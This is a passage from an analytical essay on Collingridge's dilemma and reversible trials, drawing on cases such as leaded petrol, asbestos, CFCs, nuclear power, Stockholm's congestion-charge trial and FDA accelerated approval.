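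The car is a harder test, because it was Collingridge's own example. In 1908 cars were small and quick to build, ran on existing roads, and came in different designs from many manufacturers. Judged by these features, the car would have looked highly corrigible, certainly more so than a railway. It became hard to change because people later arranged their homes, shops and jobs around it, and no one could have learned that by examining the car. So a technology's features can show that it is inflexible from the start, as with a plant that takes ten years to build, but not that it will remain flexible once people depend on it.

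Croy's objection is less damaging when rough predictions are enough, as they sometimes are. A power station that can burn either oil or gas costs more than one that burns only oil. To decide whether it is worth the extra money, the owner needs to estimate how far the two prices are likely to move apart, which is easier than forecasting either price. Cooper recommends that electricity planners look for the cheapest reliable supply, but also hedge against risk, keep options open and protect themselves against what they don't know.

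Croy wanted to moderate Collingridge's advice rather than discard it. He proposed that the alternatives under development should always include some that can be corrected later, and that they should be more varied the less people know. As knowledge grows, the case for particular designs gets stronger. He also doubted that every new technology is equally new. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, because they had lived with cars for most of a century.

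In schools, Croy preferred software that advises teachers to software that makes their decisions for them. He thought that human teachers adapted better to unfamiliar situations and were easier to correct, unless computers came to rival human judgment and learning. Because of that condition, his argument is weaker now than it was in 1996. But the school district that replaced its teachers with AI tutors would have had another reason to follow his advice. If the tutors had only assisted the teachers, the teachers would still have been in their jobs at month 30, when the district was ready to go back.

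### What later users left out

Responsible innovation is a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, listen to the public and respond to what they learn. The European Union made it a theme across Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation drew on Collingridge mainly for the information problem. Some had taken up corrigibility, usually calling it "responsiveness". These writers had paid much less attention to his other proposals, such as making technologies insensitive to error, escaping the hedging circle, reducing the dogmatism of experts and avoiding excessive scale.

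Genus and Stirling think the most serious omission is accountability, which lets people outside the innovating institutions make those institutions answer for the direction they have taken. Without it, public engagement may be limited to how to introduce a technology that powerful organisations have already chosen. Collingridge wanted debate to also cover technologies already in wide use, and to continue for as long as possible, even if it sometimes led people to reverse deep commitments. A single review at the end of a stage does not meet that standard.

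They also criticise Collingridge for never saying how to determine who counts as affected, or how people with little power could influence a decision. Those questions would be pressing in a staged transformation, where the people a stage changes most might be a small minority, children, or people who had already moved away.

Genus and Stirling propose judging an innovation by qualities visible in the present: inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. This requires no distant forecasts, but it has the same weakness as Collingridge's 1982 answer. For example, the car would have done well on several of these qualities in 1908.

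### Judging a technology by its purpose

Another possibility is to start with what a technology is for. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. Collingridge was concerned that people lack knowledge of a technology's consequences. But Liebert and Schmidt argue that much modern research, which they call technoscience, has practical purposes from the beginning. People can therefore debate whether they want its aims before there is a product. Liebert and Schmidt don't think this eliminates the dilemma. They are also wary of Collingridge's solution, because people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

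Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, develops this into a method called prospective technology assessment. Assessors separate what a field could realistically achieve from the hype around it, and use experience with earlier technologies to anticipate side effects. He applies it to synthetic biology, the attempt to design organisms for practical use. In 2010 the research entrepreneur Craig Venter predicted that synthetic organisms might start a new industrial revolution, help to replace oil and capture carbon dioxide. Schmidt examines the idea behind such promises, which is to use living systems' ability to organise themselves. He concludes that a technology built on self-organisation would be highly autonomous and that its risks would be hard to assess. Assessors can give this warning about control while the field is still young.

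Applied to leaded petrol, the method would have gained more from past experience with lead than from a debate about the additive's purpose. There was little to object to in stopping engines from knocking, but people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. A staged transformation towards ways of life that no one has tried would have fewer precedents, so early assessment would depend more on purposes. People could at least ask what a stage was for, and who wanted it, while it was still easy to refuse. Möller and Grießhammer point out in *Prospective technology assessment in the Anthropocene* that such early evaluation is still not standard.

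In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to searching for a solution at all. He argues that anyone who treats the dilemma as a problem to solve is already treating the future as something people can design, and that technology assessors who claim to have solved it share the conceit of the technologists they assess. Collingridge has a partial defence, because he asked only that people remain able to change course. That defence is weaker for a staged transformation if AI systems choose the destination first and people vote only on the steps towards it.

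## How often has society found out too late?

Collingridge took his examples mainly from the 1960s and 1970s, and the list of technologies that turned out badly is now much longer. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in different hazards worked out when the early warnings came, how people responded and what the result cost. A second volume (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol.

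### Four delays

In the table, "evidence accepted" is the year by which officials or most scientists treated the harm as established. "Effective action" is the year of the first lasting rule that banned the use or began to phase it out. Both dates involve some judgment. CFCs are gases, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, that damage the ozone layer.

| Case | First credible warning | Evidence accepted | Effective action | Warning to evidence | Evidence to action |
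|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 | 1998 | 32 years | 68 years |
| Indoor lead paint (US) | 1892 | 1925 | 1971 | 33 years | 46 years |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1977 | 1976 | 55 years | 1 year early |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | 14 years | 1 year early |

Asbestos and lead paint are mainly examples of the control problem, because most of the delay came after people knew about the harm. Lead paint is the clearer example. In 1892 an Australian doctor linked it to the poisoning of ten children. Australia and much of Europe banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, largely to protect painters, while American manufacturers could sell it for interior walls until 1971. Americans had the same evidence but took about forty years longer to act on it. According to the European Environment Agency, one reason for such delays is that the costs of prevention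 are usually immediate and fall on someone in particular, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread more widely.

Asbestos had both problems. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were jagged like glass. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. No one checked his story. In 1930 two government inspectors published a study of 363 asbestos workers. Two-thirds of those with at least twenty years in the industry had asbestosis, a lung disease, but none of those with less than four years did. A four-year trial of asbestos work, followed by a careful medical review, would therefore have found nothing wrong. The 1930 figures were probably too low, because the inspectors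 examined only current workers, and the sickest had left.

Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931 and brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. By then doctors had found that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a cancer that can result from a few months' exposure and appears forty years later on average. Factories had reduced their dust by that time, so their owners could always reply that the sick had worked under the old conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". A staged transformation could produce the same gap every few years, since each new stage would change the conditions covered by the latest evidence.

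Governments handled CFCs much better. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) describes the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as arguably the most successful environmental treaty in history. It came thirteen years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then, the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries had already stopped using them in spray cans. Governments signed the treaty while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and a panel led by NASA settled the matter the following year. But Joe Farman, who had led the team that discovered the hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that when ministers accepted a complete phase-out in March 1989, it was more by luck than judgment.

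### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is an especially useful case because its history included a trial period, a pause and an expert review, much as a staged transformation would.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later invented CFCs, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. Midgley assured the Surgeon General that the average street would be free of detectable lead, but admitted that no one had collected experimental data.

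Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Within two years at least eleven workers had died at the plants that made the additive, and many more had hallucinated. Workers called one plant the "house of butterflies" after the insects they imagined there. New York State banned the fuel. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference to decide whether sales should resume.

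Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma in his book 55 years later. Emery Hayhurst was an Ohio health official whom Ethyl was also paying as a consultant, though few people knew it. He argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisoning, and that none had appeared.

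The industry's main scientific witness was Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist from the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired to investigate the deaths. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". A physician who had treated the workers wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had shown it was safe. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that Kehoe's offer left critics to prove the danger, by a standard that the industry set. Kehoe had promised a reversal, but no one had agreed what evidence would trigger it or who would look for that evidence.

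An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure and wider use might still cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to leave further research to the industry, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all of it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling Ethyl's petrol dangerous. By the late 1930s at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead.

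Kehoe became the leading authority on lead. He was Ethyl's medical director from 1925 to 1958, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, and ran a laboratory funded by the lead and car industries. He based his case on the claim that some lead in the body was normal. He had found it in factory workers who never handled the additive. When critics objected that the whole factory was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead.

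Kehoe concluded from this work, and from experiments that exposed volunteers to lead, that the body could get rid of the lead it ordinarily took in and that poisoning began only above a threshold. For young children he put the threshold at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood (about a decilitre). But doctors at the time recognised childhood lead poisoning only once it was severe, and the children they diagnosed generally had levels above 80. The threshold reflected how ill a child had to be before a doctor noticed. Children with less lead and milder symptoms didn't count as evidence against it, because no one had diagnosed them.

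The first effective challenge came from outside medicine, from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He was measuring tiny amounts of lead to work out the age of the Earth, and kept finding his samples contaminated. He built an unusually clean laboratory and compared modern lead levels with those in ancient ice. In 1965 he estimated that the typical American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural level. Kehoe considered air safe to breathe at a concentration a hundred times higher than that. He reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended printing it so that everyone could see its faults. Patterson later lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

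Patterson also told a Senate hearing in 1966 that harm increases gradually with exposure, with no sharp line between healthy and poisoned people. Later research supported him. American health authorities lowered the blood lead level they considered a concern from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 10 in the early 1990s. By the later standard, 78 percent of American children aged one to five had too much lead in their blood in the late 1970s.

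Leaded petrol lost its market partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit to its new cars to comply with the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. It issued one in 1973, the industry challenged it, and an appeal court upheld it in 1976. The EPA formally recognised the harm to people without obvious symptoms in 1977. By 1980 refiners were using half as much lead, and the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37 percent.

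Lead was therefore fairly easy to take out of petrol, even after fifty years. The evidence took so long to emerge because the people with the most to lose from it controlled the research. The effects of the lead were much harder to undo. Americans had burned more than six million tons of it in petrol by 1985, and much of that is still in the soil. The damage to children's brains is mostly permanent.

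### Which risks do people manage well?

These histories suggest that Collingridge was right, at least sometimes. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson argues that the dilemma is real but uneven, since people know much more about some kinds of risk than about others, and can control some much more easily.

Parson argues that wealthy democracies have done well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. The effects of sulphur and soot, for example, are already known, even when the machine emitting them is new. Regulators still tend to act late. As Parson puts it, people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. But the case for regulation gets stronger as the number of cars grows and engineers develop cheaper controls, so the rules eventually catch up. This works only if the environment can tolerate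 the damage in the meantime and nothing collapses suddenly.

Societies have also managed some poorly understood risks by building in precautions. Airlines and nuclear power stations have backup equipment, strict procedures and trained staff. Both industries have relatively few operators to supervise, and almost everyone agrees that a disaster must not happen.

Parson's other successes involve extreme risks from scientific research. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that altered organisms might escape from the first experiments in combining DNA from different species. Researchers paused the work, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter safety rules. Physicists later assessed whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Knowledge was very weak in these cases, but control was strong, because research depends on public funding and takes place in small communities whose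 members know one another. Parson admits that the assessments may have been little more than ritual, and that humanity may have been lucky. When he wrote, a similar pause was in force on experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. The US government lifted it in 2017 and ordered a new one in 2025.

His first difficult cases are products that turned out to cause harm in ways nobody had known about. Smog, acid rain and the effect of CFCs on ozone were all surprises, and the products responsible were already in wide use. Scientists sincerely disagreed at first, and companies whose business was threatened raised objections that could be hard to tell apart from the scientific ones.

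Other risks are hard to foresee and control because they depend on how people respond to a technology. When cars use less fuel, for example, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. Parson also mentions the effect of smartphones and social media on teenagers, and the possibility of an arms race among parents who can enhance their children genetically. Controlling such effects means controlling behaviour, which raises questions of personal liberty.

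His last difficult group is technologies without clear boundaries, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a rule for the whole field can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

Asbestos and leaded petrol don't fit this scheme well. Lead was one of the oldest known poisons, and British officials knew by 1930 what asbestos dust did to the lungs, yet controls took decades to follow. Parson could answer that harm from small doses of lead was a new mechanism, since he includes materials that people had thought harmless at low levels. But several experts had described that danger in 1925, and whether a risk counted as familiar depended partly on who funded the research.

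### Nuclear power

Collingridge considered nuclear power the strongest example of the dilemma. Parson calls its safety record a remarkable success. He cites projections of no deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island, close to none among the public at Fukushima, and about 4,000 from Chernobyl, plus some 35 people who died soon after the accident. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson suggests that replacing those plants with Soviet reactors would have saved lives even with up to three accidents like Chernobyl a year.

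By Parson's figures, three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100 people, so the claim is correct, but only just. It also depends on which estimate for Chernobyl is used. Parson notes that an earlier United Nations estimate was 10,000 deaths, which would make two accidents a year worse than coal. His figure of about fifty deaths from the Fukushima evacuation now looks far too low. Japanese authorities have since linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among evacuees. Even so, nuclear power has been much safer than its critics expected in the 1970s.

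But Collingridge's complaint was largely about flexibility, and a good safety record doesn't make a reactor quicker to build or easier to replace. Germany was able to reverse course, but it decided in 2011 to close all its reactors and didn't shut the last one until 2023. Parson also accepts that waste storage and the spread of material for weapons remain unresolved. He makes a good case that precaution can make up for poor knowledge, but he doesn't show that a country can easily leave nuclear power once it depends on it.

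### Australia's age limit

Social media is one of Parson's difficult cases, and Australia is now trying to reverse part of it. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty.

Instagram had been available for fifteen years by then. Once the government had decided to act, however, Parliament passed the law in about a week, in November 2024, and gave companies a year to prepare. A national rule also helps with a problem that families could not solve alone. Like the farmer whose neighbours all spray pesticides, a child who quits social media while others stay gains little, and also loses touch with friends. Under the new law, a whole class should leave at once.

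In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than the number of Australians aged 8 to 15, because many children had several accounts. The figure is evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stayed away, since a child can open a new account with a false age, borrow someone else's, or watch videos without logging in.

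The effects on children are harder to measure than the number of accounts. The limit took effect for every child in the country on the same day, so researchers have no similar group of Australian children who kept their accounts. They can compare Australia with other countries, or children just under 16 with those just over, but friends in the two age groups influence one another. The law requires an independent review within two years. By then, a child who was 14 when the limit began will be 16 and allowed to have an account again. If social media did that child lasting harm at 12, a finding that the law worked well would not help them or others who grew up before the limit.

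### Where would a planned transformation fit?

A planned social transformation would belong mainly with Parson's difficult cases. Its effects would come almost entirely through how people respond to it, and few of its risks would come from anything as measurable as lead in the blood. A label such as "the new way of living" would cover many separate changes to work, schooling and family life. If no one had lived that way before, the transformation might also do harm through a mechanism no one had thought to look for.

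However, its planners could copy some of the conditions that made research easier to control. A first stage might involve a few thousand volunteers, one source of funding and an agreed power to stop, particularly if it were planned from the start as a temporary trial. These advantages would shrink as the stages grew. Biologists could pause their DNA experiments because only a few laboratories did them. A stage that has reached a whole country has millions of participants, many with jobs and homes that depend on it.

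For difficult risks, Parson advises intervening earlier, before the evidence is firm, and adjusting the controls as people learn more. He would also delegate more decisions to technically competent bodies, which he admits would move some power away from democratic ones. That is awkward for a proposal in which the people who live through a stage are meant to judge it. But the asbestos and lead cases suggest that they couldn't judge it without help. Workers with three years in an asbestos factory felt well, and parents could not see that their children had lost a few points of IQ. People living through a stage would need independent researchers to look for harms they couldn't notice themselves, and to keep looking after the stage had ended.

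### The cases no one remembers

None of this shows how often society finds out too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* started from known hazards and looked back for warnings about them. It gave much less attention to warnings about things that proved harmless and to dangers that regulators dealt with in good time.

Suppose 200 new technologies each attract an early warning, and 40 turn out to be harmful. Regulators catch 30 of those in time and miss 10, which become famous. Regulators would have acted too late on one in four of the harmful technologies and one in twenty of all 200, but a book about the famous ten would suggest that society always acts too late. A government that banned all 200 at the first warning would have prevented every disaster but lost 160 harmless technologies. No one has made such a count for real technologies, so the actual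 proportions could be quite different. The European Environment Agency accepts that regulators must weigh the consequences of restricting too much against those of permitting too much, and that people could not have foreseen some of the harm.

Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Deane listed asbestos as one of four dusty trades that came under observation that year, and a minister who read her report in 1898 could not have known that asbestos was the one people would remember.

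A list of late discoveries is also biased in the other direction, because it can include only harms that someone has discovered. In 1950 no one would have put mesothelioma on such a list, although many of the people who would die of it had already breathed in asbestos dust.

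## Can a trial be built so that it really can be ended?

No trial of a reasonable length could have revealed a cancer that takes forty years to appear. The effects of a change in traffic show up much sooner, often within days. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering and leaving the city centre, then stopped and asked residents whether they wanted the charge back.

### Stockholm's seven months

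The trial began as a political bargain. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the city's mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum, and politicians agreed to hold one after the trial. Eliasson was responsible for the early design of the system and chaired the panel that scrutinised its evaluation, so he isn't a detached observer.

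Cameras at 18 points around the inner city photographed number plates. Each crossing cost 10 to 20 kronor (about 1 to 2 euros), depending on the time of day. The charge was meant to cut traffic into and out of the inner city by 10 to 15 percent. Traffic fell on the first day and settled after a few weeks at about 22 percent below its 2005 level. On the main roads into and out of the centre, delays fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon. The city had also put on extra buses, but they accounted for at most 0.1 percentage points of the fall in traffic. A traffic model had predicted a drop of 16 percent, which several experts had dismissed as unrealistic.

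The charge ended on 31 July, and traffic returned at once to almost its old level. It stayed 5 to 10 percent below 2005, probably because some drivers had formed new habits, although roadworks made these measurements less reliable. In September, 53 percent of valid votes in the city favoured bringing the charge back. The parties that had opposed the charge won the elections held on the same day, but they had promised to respect the referendum result. The charge returned in August 2007, and traffic fell by nearly as much as before. The evidence that the charge reduced traffic is unusually good, because a coincidence is very unlikely to have begun in January 2006, reversed in August and happened again a year later.

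Of the three times, evidence came first, within about a month. The charge ended automatically in the seventh month, and lock-in came later. By the end of 2007, politicians had committed the revenue to a new bypass, as part of a transport package worth around 10 billion euros, and no party proposed abolishing the charge after that. In January 2016 the peak charge rose by 75 percent, according to *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (2018). Stockholm could have abandoned the charge quite easily in 2006, but a few years later it would have had to find other money for the bypass.

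The result also depended on who voted. Some surrounding municipalities held their own non-binding referendums, and adding their votes to the city's gives a majority against the charge. That total is misleading too, because the only surrounding municipalities that voted were ones where polls already showed a majority against it.

### Why did people change their minds?

In the spring of 2004, 43 percent of Stockholm's residents said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge. Support fell to 34 percent just before the trial, then rose to 53 percent during it, 65 percent by December 2007 and 72 percent by late 2013.

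Eliasson found that shorter queues explained much less of the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge than he and his colleagues had supposed. In *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (2009), Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues had thought it pivotal that the time savings were large enough for the public to notice. But when Eliasson compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), he found that people's beliefs about the effects of the charge had changed only a little. Support dipped before the trial and rose after it even among people who had no car. Among those who paid most often, it rose from 15 percent to 53 percent. Eliasson suggests that people stopped treating the charge as a moral issue about driving and came to see it as an ordinary tool of traffic policy. In his view, the referendum had made the charge legitimate,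 and spending the money on a road signalled that there was nothing wrong with being a driver.

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and support for it rose. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used a two-wave survey to compare the possible explanations. The main reason was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever arrangement already exists. None of the rise came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

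A trial may therefore gain support simply by being in place, which leaves open whether that support is good evidence. Stockholm's design offered some protection against this, because the charge had been off for several weeks when people voted, so a "no" meant leaving things as they were. But the gap was short, and people had already had seven months to get used to the charge.

Drivers also failed to notice about three-quarters of the reduction in their own car trips. In 2006, 29 percent of people surveyed said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in a 2007 survey only 13 percent said they had become more positive during 2006. Anyone who had waited until the end of the trial and relied on people's memories would have missed most of these changes.

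### Gothenburg's referendum

Gothenburg introduced its congestion charge without an end date, and traffic across the charging line fell by about 12 percent. In September 2014 the city held a consultative referendum, and 57 percent voted against the charge. *Explaining voting behavior in the Gothenburg congestion tax referendum* (Hansla, Hysing and colleagues, 2017) found that attitudes had become more positive since the charge began, but not enough for it to win the vote. The peak charge went up by 22 percent in January 2015, and in March the council voted to keep the scheme.

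The council had a practical reason to keep the charge, whose main purpose was to raise 90 million euros a year towards a large package of transport projects (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2015, *The Gothenburg congestion charge*). A local campaigner quoted in Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* said that a massive majority on the council supported the tunnel and that there was no other way in sight to pay for it.

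Stockholm and Gothenburg used the same kind of cameras and could have switched them off equally fast, but Gothenburg, unlike Stockholm, had already committed the money when it held its vote.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters then have to pass new legislation to keep it, because opponents need only prevent a renewal. In 1994 the US Congress banned assault weapons for ten years, and it let the ban expire in September 2004.

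Other temporary laws have lasted much longer. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Texas has reviewed its state agencies under a sunset law since the late 1970s, and has abolished dozens but renewed most. Britain's income tax still expires every year on 5 April, and Parliament has kept renewing it since the nineteenth century.

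These examples don't show how often an expiry date matters, but they suggest when it is likely to. No public budget depended on the weapons ban, and a strong lobby wanted it gone. A government that let income tax lapse could not pay its staff. An expiry date forces a decision, but people can come to depend on a law before it expires.

### Medicines approved early

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) accelerated approval works something like a staged trial for new medicines. A company may sell a drug based on a substitute measure, such as whether tumours shrink, but must then run further studies to confirm that patients benefit. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient.

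*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Half of the withdrawals took more than 3.8 years, and a quarter took more than 7.9. The withdrawals are 18 percent of all the approvals. Calculating the proportion of failed drugs that lost their approval would require counting the failed trials.

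Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time to withdraw an approval fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Part of the drop may be because recent approvals have not existed long enough for a slow withdrawal. Late studies are still a problem. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of the 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States were past the deadline for their studies.

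An approval continues after a missed deadline until someone ends it, usually the manufacturer, which has the most to lose. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), which covers all kinds of medicine, found that manufacturers had requested 92 percent of withdrawals. When a manufacturer resists, the process can take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory study found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the decision to withdraw the drug, and the approval didn't end until April 2023.

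Many patients may take a drug with accelerated approval before its confirmatory trial is finished. RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal* describes research on three drugs that later failed these trials. While the approvals lasted, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard treatment. Doctors do seem able to change treatments once they have the evidence. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that use fell after a negative result, even when the drug was still on sale for another condition. Doctors could return to the older treatments because these were still available, but the change came too late for patients who had already missed them.

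### The value of being able to stop

Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait a year to see how good AI becomes. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and his numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

In his main example, the firm's yearly earnings from AI equal its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. Its skill starts at 0.8 and the quality at 1. Installing a system costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2 before the firm decides whether to install. If the firm installs now, it earns 0.8 at once and its skill rises to 1.0. Suppose, though, that the system it installs now gets only a fifth of any later improvement in AI. Next year's money counts for 5 percent less than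 this year's.

Tewari allows for a range of improvements. The arithmetic is easier to follow if AI either stays at 1 or reaches 2.6, with equal chances.

| Choice now | Result next year if AI stays at 1 | Result next year if AI reaches 2.6 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.10 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pilot, then decide | 0 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Pilot, then install whatever happens | −0.80 | 1.12 | 0.03 |

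The pilot is the best choice here because the extra skill is valuable if AI improves, while the firm loses only 0.12 if it doesn't. For the same reason, Tewari finds that more uncertainty about the future of AI makes pilots and waiting more valuable, but not immediate installation. Two changes would reverse the ranking. If the installed system could capture 90 percent of later improvements, installing now would be worth 0.43. If the pilot taught the firm nothing useful, the pilot would be worth 0.12 less than waiting.

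The last row, added to Tewari's model, describes a firm that calls its first step a pilot but never seriously considers stopping. This firm does slightly worse than one that waits. In this example, more than nine-tenths of the pilot's value comes from the ability to stop.

Unlike Tewari's firm, which always stops when it should, real organisations often carry on too long, as the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal warned in 2004. They were writing about "real options", which are rights, but not obligations, to take a later step such as expanding or abandoning a project. In Tewari's summary, they caution that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the right is credible, the possible loss is limited and a meaningful decision remains. The people running a disappointing project can ask for more time or find it a new purpose. Stockholm's charge gained a new purpose in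 this way when it began to pay for a road. Tewari advises firms to decide in advance which observable result would lead from a pilot to full deployment and which would end the pilot.

### What an ending depends on

The Swedish charges and the medicines differ in ways that help to explain which of them people could end.

| | Stockholm, 2006 | Gothenburg, from 2013 | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
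| **Old system** | Roads and buses unchanged or better | Roads and buses still running | Older treatments still available |
| **Reach** | One city for seven months | One city, no end date | Eligible patients nationwide |
| **If no one acts** | The charge stops | The charge continues | The drug stays on sale |
| **Measure set beforehand** | 10–15 percent less traffic | A revenue target, but none for congestion | A confirmatory study, sometimes overdue |
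| **Who decides** | Voters, before anyone had committed the revenue | A council that needed the revenue | The FDA, usually at the manufacturer's request |

Keeping the old system running is probably the most important of these, because without it people have nothing to return to when the trial ends. The school district in the earlier example had no old system to return to when its AI tutors failed. Limiting a trial's reach reduces both the harm a mistake can do and the number of people whose jobs or investments would give them a reason to defend the trial.

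Ending a trial by default matters most when the evidence is disputed. If people cannot agree whether the trial has worked, it stops, and its supporters have to make the case for starting again. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, the drug stays on sale during any disagreement or delay.

Someone also has to choose the measure and the comparison before the results come in. Kehoe's promise to withdraw leaded petrol meant little because no one had chosen either. Stockholm had a numerical target and a good baseline, because traffic into the centre had hardly changed for about fifteen years. Comparisons with a baseline get weaker over time, however. Eliasson notes that between any two years, 20 to 25 percent of Stockholm's workforce change jobs or start work, and 15 to 20 percent of the population move house, so after a few years there is little point in asking how a particular person adapted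 to the charge.

The decision to end a trial should belong to someone who loses nothing if it ends and who also has the authority to end it. The Trump administration did not depend on the revenue from New York's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, and tried to terminate it. A federal judge rejected the attempt in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026). Such a dispute can delay action by years, so who may stop a trial needs to be settled before it begins.

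Building a trial that can be ended costs money. Stockholm's system cost 1.9 billion kronor, including its first year of operation, and most of that would have been wasted if residents had voted no. The short timetable also pushed up the price. Because the trial lasted only seven months, the system had to work from the first day, so its operators staffed a call centre for 30,000 calls a day but received around 1,500. The main contractor later said a similar system could be built for half as much.

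### Changes that no one can try this way

Limiting a trial's reach makes it less informative when an effect depends on everyone taking part. Suppose Stockholm had charged only one driver in twenty, chosen at random. If those drivers had cut their trips by 22 percent, total traffic would have fallen by about 1 percent, and no one would have noticed a difference in the queues. The charge had to cover the whole city to work. Paying a basic income to a thousand volunteers can show how they use the money, but not what would happen to wages and rents if everybody received it. Some changes have to be tried across a whole country before the results are informative, and a trial of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere may need to be nearly as large as the full scheme.

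A known end date also affects how people behave. Few people would move house because of a charge that lasts seven months. Eliasson reports that drivers' sensitivity to Stockholm's charge rose by about a fifth between 2006 and 2009, which fits the idea that people find more ways to adapt over time. A temporary trial can therefore understate both the benefits and the harms of a permanent change. Because it discourages people from rearranging their lives around the new system, the trial stays easy to end, but planners learn little from it about how entrenched the change would become. They could get more realistic behaviour by telling people the change was permanent, but then people would start to sell their houses and retrain, which would make the trial harder to end.

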